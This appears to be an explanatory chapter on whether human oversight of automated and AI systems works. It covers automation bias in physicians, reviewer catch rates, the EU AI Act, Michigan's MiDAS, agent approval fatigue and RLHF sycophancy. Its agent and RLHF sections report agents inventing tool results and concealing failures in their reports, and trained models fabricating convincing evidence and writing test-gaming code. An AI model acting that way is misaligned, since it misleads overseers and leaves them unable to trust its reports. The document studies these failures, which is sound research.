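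Operators lose manual skills that they don't use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may be out of practice at running the plant by hand. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs better control than usual. They also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, which someone who has to take over within seconds can't do. Early operators of automated plants could draw on what they had learned by running the plant by hand, but their successors would never learn it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which almost never need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

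### What changes when the machine learns

Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* extends the argument to AI with five more ironies. The first, that AI is still not very intelligent, is now dated. Endsley wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT could only rephrase what was in its data and predict the next word, but AI systems have since produced new results in mathematics and science. The other four are about how well people can understand AI, make up for its weaknesses, find its limits and biases, and judge how far to trust what it writes. These four problems remain as AI improves, and Endsley expects some to get worse.

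People can often manage an unreliable system by watching it closely when it tends to fail. To do that, they have to notice when they have lost track of what is going on, and they are bad at this. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own awareness were barely related to their actual awareness. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported that they had become more complacent.

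Learning systems create two further problems. A reviewer may spend several months working out where a program goes wrong, only for an update to make her knowledge obsolete, perhaps without anyone telling her. And a chatbot writes its good and bad answers in the same confident prose, which removes clues that people normally use to judge information, such as its source, its age and whether other sources disagree. An obvious remedy is to make the AI cite its sources, which researchers have now tried with doctors.

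### Doctors who get wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), the best-known study of automation bias in medicine, predates today's models. In it, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists did far worse when the suggestion was wrong.

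Training in how AI works does not remove the effect either. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which flawed suggestions from a language model lowered diagnostic accuracy even among physicians with AI-literacy training. The result does not show whether doctors without the training would have done worse.

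In an August 2026 study by Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could revise their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones, and only one physician did worse with the AI than without it.

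The problem arose in the 48 cases where the physician was right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no citation supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. A passage about the right disease or drug can look like support without establishing the answer. Citations also helped physicians accept good advice. When physicians were wrong and the model was right, they switched to the model's answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it and 34% of the time if they didn't.

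These subgroups are small, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the citations. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so some may have found a citation convincing because they already believed the answer. The study also had no group that took a second look without the AI, so part of the overall gain may come from reconsidering.

A pathology trial seems much more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases twice, four weeks apart, once with an AI program and once without, giving 5,264 pairs of diagnoses. With the program, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and all eight pathologists improved. Pathologists who were right without the program adopted a wrong answer from it in only 12 pairs (0.2%).

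The pathologists missed most of the program's errors. The program was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 diagnoses. The pathologists' final answer was correct in 26 of those cases (about 22%) and matched the program's error in 93.

For advice to do this kind of harm, the AI has to be wrong where the doctor was right, and the doctor then has to give way. Working out the two steps separately shows where the studies differ:

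| | Dermatology questions | Lung pathology |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 736 | 5,264 |
| AI wrong, doctor right alone | 48 (6.5%) | at most 39 (0.7%) |
| Doctor gave way | 17 (35% of those) | 12 (at least 31% of those) |
| Share of all decisions spoiled this way | 2.3% | 0.2% |

The pathologists were about as likely as the dermatologists, or more so, to abandon a correct answer when the AI was wrong. They did it less often overall because they had far fewer opportunities. Their program was wrong 2.3% of the time, while the language model got about 14% of the questions wrong in the pool from which Chanda and colleagues drew their questions. In 81 of the 120 cases where the pathology program was wrong, the pathologist had also been wrong without it and so had no correct answer to abandon. The comparison is rough, since a pathologist who reads the same slide twice in a month may change her mind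 for reasons unrelated to the AI.

The low harm may not carry over to other uses of the same program. Guo and colleagues also tested how well it predicted whether a cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, a task that was not in the trial with pathologists. It wrongly predicted spread in 95 of 300 patients who had none. If doctors deferred to the program on that task as often as they did in the trial, they would change many more correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

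In the pathology trial, pathologists made more errors by rejecting the program's correct answers than by accepting its wrong ones. About 440 of the diagnoses they made with its help were wrong, and the program had been right in roughly 340 of those cases, so it would have scored better alone. A hospital that responded by telling pathologists to be more sceptical of the program could easily make their diagnoses worse.

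### A better machine with a worse reviewer

In a hypothetical example, a machine errs in 5% of 10,000 decisions, and its reviewer catches 80% of the errors. The designer replaces it with a machine that errs in 1% of them and assumes the reviewer will still catch 80%. Her catch rate falls to 30%, so she misses 70 errors instead of the 20 the designer expected.

| | Machine A | Machine B, as planned | Machine B, in use |
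|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 400 | 80 | 30 |
| Errors that pass | 100 | 20 | 70 |

The designer promised 20 errors and delivered 70, so anyone who relied on the promise faces three and a half times the risk they expected. B is still better than A, which lets through 100 errors, as many as B would if the reviewer caught nothing. With a smaller improvement in the machine, however, weaker review could make the overall result worse than before. If the new machine erred in 4% of decisions and the catch rate fell from 80% to 70%, 120 errors would get through.

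Part of a drop in the catch rate from 80% to 30% would happen even with an ideal reviewer. Suppose that each file gives her an impression of how wrong it looks. The impressions form one bell curve for right files and another of the same width for wrong files, with an average two standard deviations higher. She sets her criterion by the cost rule above and counts a missed error as about 14 times as bad as a needless objection. With machine A, she then catches 80% of the errors. With machine B, the same rule and the same ability to tell right files from wrong ones give her a catch rate of about 51%. She misses 49 errors but makes about 230 needless objections instead of about 1,170. A fall to 30% would also take some complacency or automation bias, but the pathologists' 22% shows that such a figure is plausible.

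The reviewer also finds fewer errors with machine B, one for every 333 files she checks, compared with one for every 25 with machine A. An employer may reasonably wonder whether checking machine B's files is the best use of her time.

### Why error rates can't simply be multiplied

Designers often justify a human check by multiplying error rates. If the machine errs in 2.3% of cases and the doctor in 16.8%, both should be wrong in about 0.4% of cases (2.3% × 16.8%). This holds only if their errors are independent, meaning that the doctor is no more likely to err in the cases where the machine does.

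If their errors in the pathology trial had been independent, the program and the pathologist would both have been wrong in about 20 of 5,264 cases. Even when the pathologists worked alone, they were wrong in at least 81 of the 120 cases that the program got wrong, or four times as many. They hadn't seen the program's answer, so automation bias can't explain the overlap, which most likely arose because some slides are hard for everybody.

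In general, if the machine errs with probability e and the reviewer with probability m, the probability that both err is

e × m + ρ × √(e(1 − e) × m(1 − m)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Simple multiplication assumes that ρ is zero. In the pathology trial it comes out at about 0.2, which sounds modest but makes joint errors four times as frequent, because e × m is so small to begin with. The formula for standing errors in the welfare agency avoids this trap only if c is the catch rate on the machine's actual errors. A manager who fills in the official's general accuracy instead has assumed independence without noticing.

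Showing reviewers the machine's answer makes them more likely to make the same mistakes. In the pathology trial, it led reviewers to change 12 correct diagnoses to match the program's wrong answer, and the final answer was wrong in 94 of the 120 cases.

The same problem occurs with two reviewers. If one person misses 41% of the events that an aid fails to announce, as the students in Skitka's study did, two people who failed independently would both miss only 17%. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with two-person crews in a later simulation. The crews were as likely as people working alone to miss what the aid had missed and to follow it when it was wrong.

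## What human oversight needs in order to work

Skitka's findings on two-person crews suggest that adding a second official to a queue of 300 files may gain an agency nothing unless it also changes what the officials can do. Many laws nonetheless rely on human oversight, in which people monitor, correct, override or stop a system. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) asked what must be true of the overseer for this reliance to make sense.

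### Four conditions, and enough time

Sterz and colleagues see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person can do this reliably only if she meets four conditions.

The welfare official needs causal power, the ability to change the outcome. She has none if the program stops a payment irreversibly before she opens the file, or if her objections go to an inbox that nobody reads. Sterz and colleagues call this kind of choice a "pseudo-option", because it only seems to make a difference. An unattractive option still counts. A worker who can halt a production line has causal power over it, even if stopping it loses her employer a day's output.

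The official needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to tell when to act and what her action will do. She has to see the claimant's payslips and know how the program interpreted them, but she doesn't have to understand its code.

A human overseer also needs self-control, meaning that she can choose a course of action and carry it out. Someone who is drunk or badly short of sleep lacks it, as does someone whose job is too dull for any normal person to concentrate on. Meeting this condition therefore depends on the job as much as on the person.

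Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning she has to want to reduce the risk. In an extreme case, a racist overseeing a university admissions program could overrule it when it ranks people of colour highly. More often, employers give honest people reasons not to object. If the official must file a report each time she overrules the program, she may let doubtful flags stand to avoid the paperwork. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more motivating work could improve overseers' intentions, though it would not stop someone who means harm.

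The conditions for effective oversight can fail together. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment involving a drone crash, in which overseers without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash and felt less knowledgeable. These self-reports don't establish that the overseers knew less, but a reviewer who thinks her decision changes nothing has little reason to find out more.

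On Sterz's account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and an effective overseer meets them and also wants to do the job. This matters when an employer blames a reviewer for an error she could not have stopped.

The definitions rely heavily on words like "sufficient". An overseer has sufficient knowledge if she knows enough to achieve her purpose, and an agency may discover that she didn't only after she has failed. Sterz and colleagues chose this vagueness deliberately, since overseeing a factory robot takes different knowledge from overseeing an admissions program. But it makes the conditions more useful for explaining why review is failing than for certifying that it works, so an agency still has to measure the catch rate.

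It also has to decide what counts as success. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe three increasingly demanding goals. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection means finding bad outputs and deciding whether to override them. Synergy means the person and the machine together do better than either would alone, which requires the person to leave good outputs untouched. The pathologists in the lung trial detected some errors but did not achieve synergy, since their program would have scored better alone.

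Time deserves a place beside the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as something that undermines the others, and Gaube and colleagues list available time among the organisational factors. Yet time per case is the easiest of all these things to measure, and a manager can ruin every other condition by getting it wrong. If N files arrive each day, each needs t hours, and an official works H hours, the agency needs

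N × t / H

officials. At an hour each, 300 files would take 38 officials instead of one. Even if five minutes were enough to clear two-thirds of the files, the agency would need about 15. If it can't pay for 15 officials, it could have the program flag fewer claims, but it can't expect an hour's judgement in 96 seconds.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, a law of 2024, sets the strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, which include programs that help decide who receives public benefits. The current wording of its main rule on oversight is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", the provider must enable overseers to:

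- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the agency that uses the system has a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

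Sterz and colleagues find that these provisions cover causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but include little about intentions. Neither article sets a minimum time per case. A court could perhaps read one into "necessary support", but a manager can't tell from the text whether 96 seconds is lawful.

The provision on automation bias covers only awareness, which did little to help Skitka's students. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. At the welfare agency, for example, the vendor could explain automation bias perfectly in its manual and still not control how many files the official gets.

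Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The checks must be separate because two people who see each other's answers can easily repeat each other's mistakes. But where lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate, they can exempt the police, border control and asylum authorities, and the police acted on the match in the American wrongful arrests described earlier.

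None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most systems, but technical standards were late, and in July EU legislators postponed the duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in the Official Journal of the European Union. The new dates are:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
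| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market before the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A welfare agency that starts using a fraud program in early 2027 and doesn't change its design would have until August 2030 to comply.

Article 22 of an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, and in most of them the person can ask for a human to step in. Because the right covers only "solely" automated decisions, an agency might try to avoid it by having someone click "approve". European data protection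 authorities have ruled out the crudest version of this by advising that oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture".

Article 22 may change, because the European Commission has proposed changing its structure as part of a wider simplification of digital law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that idea in an early draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on the wider package on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks would begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own position.

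### Green's argument against oversight policies

A critic might accept everything Sterz and colleagues say and conclude that lawmakers should stop relying on human oversight, because real overseers so rarely meet the conditions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, comes close to this view. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". His argument runs roughly as follows:

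1. These policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. The condition protects the public only if overseers can recognise and correct the algorithm's errors.
3. Most evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
4. So the condition gives the public little protection.
5. It still reassures policymakers and the public, and it shifts blame from the leaders who chose the algorithm to frontline staff.
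6. So oversight policies legitimize flawed algorithms that governments should have improved or rejected.

Green's best illustration of the first premise is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if scores never change a sentence, there is no reason to use them. If they do, the court had to decide whether they were good enough to influence sentences, and it could not settle this by pointing to the judge's discretion.

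The second premise is a little too strong, because a person in the process may serve other purposes, such as giving a claimant someone who can listen and explain. But the policies in Green's survey mostly promise protection against errors and bias, and an official who is sympathetic but corrects no mistakes does not provide that protection.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often make the opposite mistake and detain defendants whom an algorithm recommended releasing. In several studies they were also harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Explaining the algorithm's output does not reliably help, and in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations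 more.

There is also evidence that people can catch an algorithm's errors, some of which Green mentions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a program that predicts whether a child will be removed from home, and an evaluation found that they overrode many of its errors. In the dermatology study, physicians who had been right on their own usually kept their answer when the language model was wrong. Much of the research suggests that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms, but this does not hold for every job. Some reviewers have information that the machine lacks, or enough expertise to recognise a bad answer.

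Green supports the fifth premise with cases. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said facial recognition had not failed, although he had also admitted the software was wrong 96% of the time. Such cases make the premise believable, but they don't show how many algorithms governments would have rejected if nobody had promised them a human reviewer, and the conclusion depends on that number.

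The obvious reply to Green is that imperfect review still catches some errors. Suppose a program gets 10% of decisions wrong and its reviewer catches 30% of those errors, leaving 7% of decisions wrong. If the agency would have used the program anyway, the reviewer spares three people in every hundred a wrong decision, and it would make no sense to remove her because she misses the other seven.

The calculation changes if the agency could adopt the program only because it had promised a reviewer, since the right comparison is then with the old way of making decisions. The oversight requirement has let in a worse system if officials working by hand got 5% of decisions wrong, but a better one if they got 12% wrong. The reply also leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. A judge who overrides ten bad recommendations and twenty good ones has caught some errors but made the overall outcome worse.

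The reply shows that weak oversight has some value, but Green's argument does not depend on denying that. He concludes that a promise of oversight should not be enough to get an algorithm approved, and he would rather agencies first produce evidence that both the algorithm and its overseers can do their jobs.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan unintentionally ran something close to a test of this reply. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for fraud by comparing what claimants and employers had reported. The agency issued some fraud findings without anyone there looking at the case, while staff were involved in others.

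In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described how claimants said MiDAS worked. The system spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period, so someone who worked for part of it and honestly claimed benefits for the rest could appear to have lied. It then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. Anyone who didn't answer within ten days could be found guilty of fraud by default and have to repay the money plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

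The agency later reviewed the findings it had made between October 2013 and August 2015. Charette (2018) reported the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum:

| | Software alone | Some human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share that were wrong | 85% | 44% |
| Wrong findings (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 |

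Findings that involved a person were wrong about half as often as fully automated ones, which supports the reply to Green. But 44% of them were still wrong, which produced about 9,900 false accusations of fraud. A rule against "solely" automated decisions, read literally, would not have applied to these findings, and this supports Green's argument.

The comparison is weaker evidence of how well staff caught errors than it seems, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. Suppose both groups started with 85 wrong flags in every 100, and staff never dropped a correct one. To bring the share of wrong findings down to 44%, staff would have had to throw out about 73 of the 85 wrong flags, or 86%. That would be a higher catch rate than in most of the experiments described so far, and it would mean that even very good reviewers could not make up for a program that was wrong so often.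 But the files that reached staff may have been different from the start. For example, if claimants who answered the questionnaire were more likely to have a person handle their case, staff could have caught far fewer errors and still ended up at 44%.

"Some human involvement" can also mean anything from a full investigation to a glance at the screen. The four conditions suggest that an auditor should have asked whether the caseworker could cancel a finding or only process it, and whether she saw the weekly pay records or only the averaged figure. An official who sees only the average can't discover that averaging caused the discrepancy, however long she looks. Where nobody reviewed the case, the conditions don't apply, and the claimant's only protection was the questionnaire she may never have seen.

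### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. American forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, to help choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Pentagon had not released its review's findings by 26 November, so the account of what went wrong comes from press reports that cite US officials.

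According to those reports, the database entry for the site was out of date. An analyst's note might have corrected it, but nobody had connected the note to the entry. People in the targeting process also ignored warnings. Some reportedly believed Maven would detect bad data by itself.

If this is right, the overseers mainly lacked epistemic access. Somebody in the organisation knew, or could have known, that the entry was wrong, but the people who approved the strike did not find out. They probably had causal power, since an officer who doubts a target can normally hold back the strike. The belief about Maven would explain why nobody checked the entry. People had to keep Maven's records accurate, but some of them were relying on Maven to detect errors in those records, so a stale entry could go unnoticed.

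The pace of targeting is harder to interpret, because many teams work at the same time and planners may have studied some targets for months before the war. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, even less time than the welfare official has for a file, but only the Pentagon's records could show how long anyone spent on the school.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Others blame human intelligence work, since people had failed to keep the entry up to date. Such failures have a precedent in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that his agency had misidentified the building and that the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at an old address.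 It was the only target the CIA had proposed in that war, so neither AI nor a crowded target list can explain the mistake.

Belgrade makes it hard to argue that Minab could have happened only with AI, but it does not rule out that the way people used Maven contributed. A stale record is a human failure, and trusting software to notice stale records is a second one that makes the first more dangerous. Which failure mattered more depends on whether a slower process, run by people who did not expect the software to help, would have found the note. The published accounts do not settle this.

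Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Companies and governments often give the same assurance that a human decides. It addresses whether a person controls the outcome, but a person with the final say over a target can still be looking at the wrong record.

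### AI agents and approval fatigue

The official in the welfare agency has only one output to check per case file. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and chooses the steps itself. An agent asked to repair a website may read hundreds of files, rewrite some, run programs and send messages, asking its user for permission along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies now build and deploy agents makes effective oversight harder and wears down the people meant to provide it.

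According to one argument, supervising an AI agent properly would require the user to follow its plans, its written reasoning, the tools it picks, the instructions it gives them and its output. Agents generate all this faster than anyone can read it, and some of it changes or disappears before the user can read it. With most agents, the overseer is also the user, who is trying to get their own work done at the same time.

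Developers of agents usually provide human oversight by having the agent stop and ask for approval. After many requests, users stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. They cite research in which experienced programmers overseeing coding agents took shortcuts, such as assuming the agent would follow its plan or that code was correct because it had passed its tests.

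Some of this inattention is reasonable. Suppose an agent asks for approval 150 times a day, and one request in a five-day week is for an action that should be stopped. To catch it, a user who reads each of the 750 requests for 30 seconds needs more than six hours. That is worth doing if the action would delete a company's customer records, but not if it would misname a folder. The user doesn't know in advance how serious the mistake will be, and the requests often look alike.

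An agent's work is also harder to verify independently than the decisions in the earlier cases. A caseworker in Michigan could in principle have checked MiDAS's output by calling the employer, who had no connection to the system. Someone overseeing an agent often relies on the agent's own account of what it did. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, invented tool results or wrote reports that concealed failures. A user who reads such a report carefully may become more confident without learning what the agent did. To check the report, she needs a record that the agent did not write, such as a log of the files it changed.

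The paper's boldest claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who work with agents for long periods lose the attention, critical judgement and skill that overseeing requires. This is plausible, and it extends Bainbridge's point about operators who lose their manual skills, but the evidence is thin for such a strong claim. Much of it comes from people who used AI to do their own work, including a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Supervising an agent is a different activity from writing an essay with AI, and a change measured during a task may not last. The evidence that overseers tire and take shortcuts is more direct, and it is enough to show that approval requests alone are a poor safeguard. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that developers may train later agents on careless approvals.

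Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it goes, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The programmers' shortcuts also suggest that people do adapt to agents, but may do so by finding quicker ways to approve their actions. Users learn from the failures they notice, so when a shortcut lets a subtle error through, they may learn only that the shortcut works.

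Another objection is that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their proposals are tools, such as showing a finished batch of changes together instead of asking about each one. But a tired user will not read a fuller log, and an explanation can itself be wrong or make her less inclined to think of alternatives. No interface can fix a shift that is too long or a job given to someone who lacks the expertise for it. This reply seems right, although tools that reduce how much a person has to read could still help.

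The last objection is that developers will align agents so well with what people want that oversight becomes unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, that current regulations require oversight anyway, and that an agent serving people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail. The point about regulations is weak, since lawmakers could repeal a requirement that had become useless. The point about conflicting needs is better. Even an agent that reschedules a meeting exactly as one colleague asked may disrupt another colleague's day.

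Better alignment would still change the overseer's job. If only one action in 100,000 were harmful, a person who had to approve every action would almost never find a problem, and she would often miss the harmful action when it came, as the volunteers did when they searched for rare tools. Her attention would be more useful on the few actions that nobody could undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending money abroad.

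## Training AI models on fallible human judgements

An approval that a tired user clicks without reading may also become training data for later models. Chatbot developers have trained models on human judgements for years. They start with a base model, which has learned to predict the next word of a text, and use people's ratings of its answers to make it more helpful. The raters have the same limits as reviewers in hospitals and welfare offices, but a mistake that many raters share can end up in the model's answers to millions of people.

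### From comparisons to behaviour

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how little human time it can take. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of feedback from people who compared pairs of very short video clips. For a chatbot, the steps are roughly these:

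1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same question.
2. A rater picks the one she prefers.
3. After collecting many such choices, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer that raters pick.
4. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring answers more often, without letting it drift too far from the original.

The reward model stands in for the raters because training takes far more judgements than people could supply.

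To turn choices into scores, the developer needs an assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))).

Here R(A) and R(B) are the values of the two answers by the rater's own standards, exp is the exponential function, and β measures how consistently she picks the better answer. She chooses at random if β is 0 and almost always picks the better answer if β is very large. With β at 1 and A better by one point, she picks A about 73% of the time. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

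*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) calls such a person "Boltzmann-rational" and extends the idea to other kinds of behaviour from which a machine might learn what people want. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the formula as a useful approximation that often works well. But the formula implies that raters hardly ever err when one answer is much better than the other. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they assumed a 10% chance that a person had answered at random.

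### Errors that more data does not remove

A rater who sometimes clicks the wrong button makes random errors. These errors pull the result towards 50–50 but don't change which answer comes out ahead, so with enough comparisons the developer can still identify the preferred answer. A systematic error pushes many raters in the same direction. OpenAI reported an early case in 2017, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. More raters watching from the same angle would not have helped. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues to the picture.

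Suppose the welfare agency is training a chatbot, and a claimant asks it whether she can still appeal. One answer is polished and confident, but it relies on a deadline that changed last year. The other explains the procedure, admits that it isn't sure of the current deadline and gives her a number to call. Raters miss the flaw 70% of the time and then prefer the polished answer. When they notice it, they prefer the honest one. With β at 1, the reward model fits these choices best if it gives the polished answer an advantage of

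ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

With 100 comparisons, the developer can estimate the 70% figure to within about nine percentage points, and with 10,000, to within about one. The extra data makes her more certain of a wrong score. Allowing for random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, slightly increases the error. The advantage rises to about 0.96 because the calculation now counts some votes for the honest answer as mistakes.

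The last step of training can then make the chatbot err more often than its raters do. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of that step. In the example, it multiplies the odds of the polished answer over the honest one by exp(k × advantage), where k is how hard the developer pushes the chatbot towards high scores. If the chatbot at first gives each answer half the time, its share of polished, flawed answers changes as follows:

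| Pressure (k) | Raters miss the flaw 40% of the time | 55% of the time | 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| 2 | 31% | 60% | 84% |
| 5 | 12% | 73% | 99% |

Raters don't have to be very good for training to reduce a mistake. If they catch it 60% of the time, strong training produces a chatbot that makes the mistake less often than they miss it. But if even slightly more than half of them miss it, the same training makes the mistake more common.

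Real reward models also have to score answers that no rater has seen, so they pick up general features such as confidence. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including one at the top of a leading benchmark. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with an admission of doubt. When only the correct answer expressed doubt, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. This resembles the welfare example, although the study did not trace the bias to particular raters.

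Raters make such mistakes for understandable reasons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that people under time pressure judge by superficial features, and that a rater forced to choose when unsure may record a preference she doesn't have. It recommends letting raters answer "unsure" without penalty.

### Can a developer work out what raters really want?

A developer who knows that raters err might try to infer their values and their errors together from what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't reveal both. They describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which is what she wants, and a "planner", which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases. For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner connects the two.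 The 70% in the example could mean any of these things:

- Raters want correct answers and often miss the flaw.
- Most raters see the flaw but care more about polish.
- Raters want the opposite of what they pick and are perfectly bad at getting it.
- Raters want nothing in particular and choose by habit.

Watching the raters for longer doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what they would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, fails too. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. Saying that a person wants to do exactly what she does adds almost nothing to that minimum, while a realistic account has to describe her values and her biases separately and so tends to be longer. Reversing both her values and her planner also gives an account about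 as simple as the realistic one. This part of the argument is less secure than the proof, because the length of a description depends on the language used to write it, and Armstrong and Mindermann call some of these results semi-formal.

The solution is to add what they call normative assumptions, which are claims about people's values or errors that observation can't establish. People make such assumptions all the time. When a chess player leaves her queen undefended, onlookers assume that she blundered rather than that she wanted to lose it. The usual formula for raters also contains a normative assumption, that their errors are noise.

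In the welfare example, the developer can easily find a better assumption, namely that people's informed judgements reflect their values more closely than their hasty ones do. Few people would object to that. She can then show raters the new deadline and ask them again. If nearly all of them switch to the honest answer, she can conclude that they had missed the flaw. The theorem is more troubling when nobody can point out the flaw, because the developer then has no informed judgements to compare with the hasty ones.

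### Models that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training makes a model more persuasive without making it more correct. They trained small language models, now well out of date, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. During training, reward models scored the answers, and two simple tests scored each program. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

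| | Passages, general reward model | Passages, task-specific reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in outputs that people approved (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after RLHF | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The trained models made up more believable evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the students' own tests but failed others. The evaluators did not put in less effort, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

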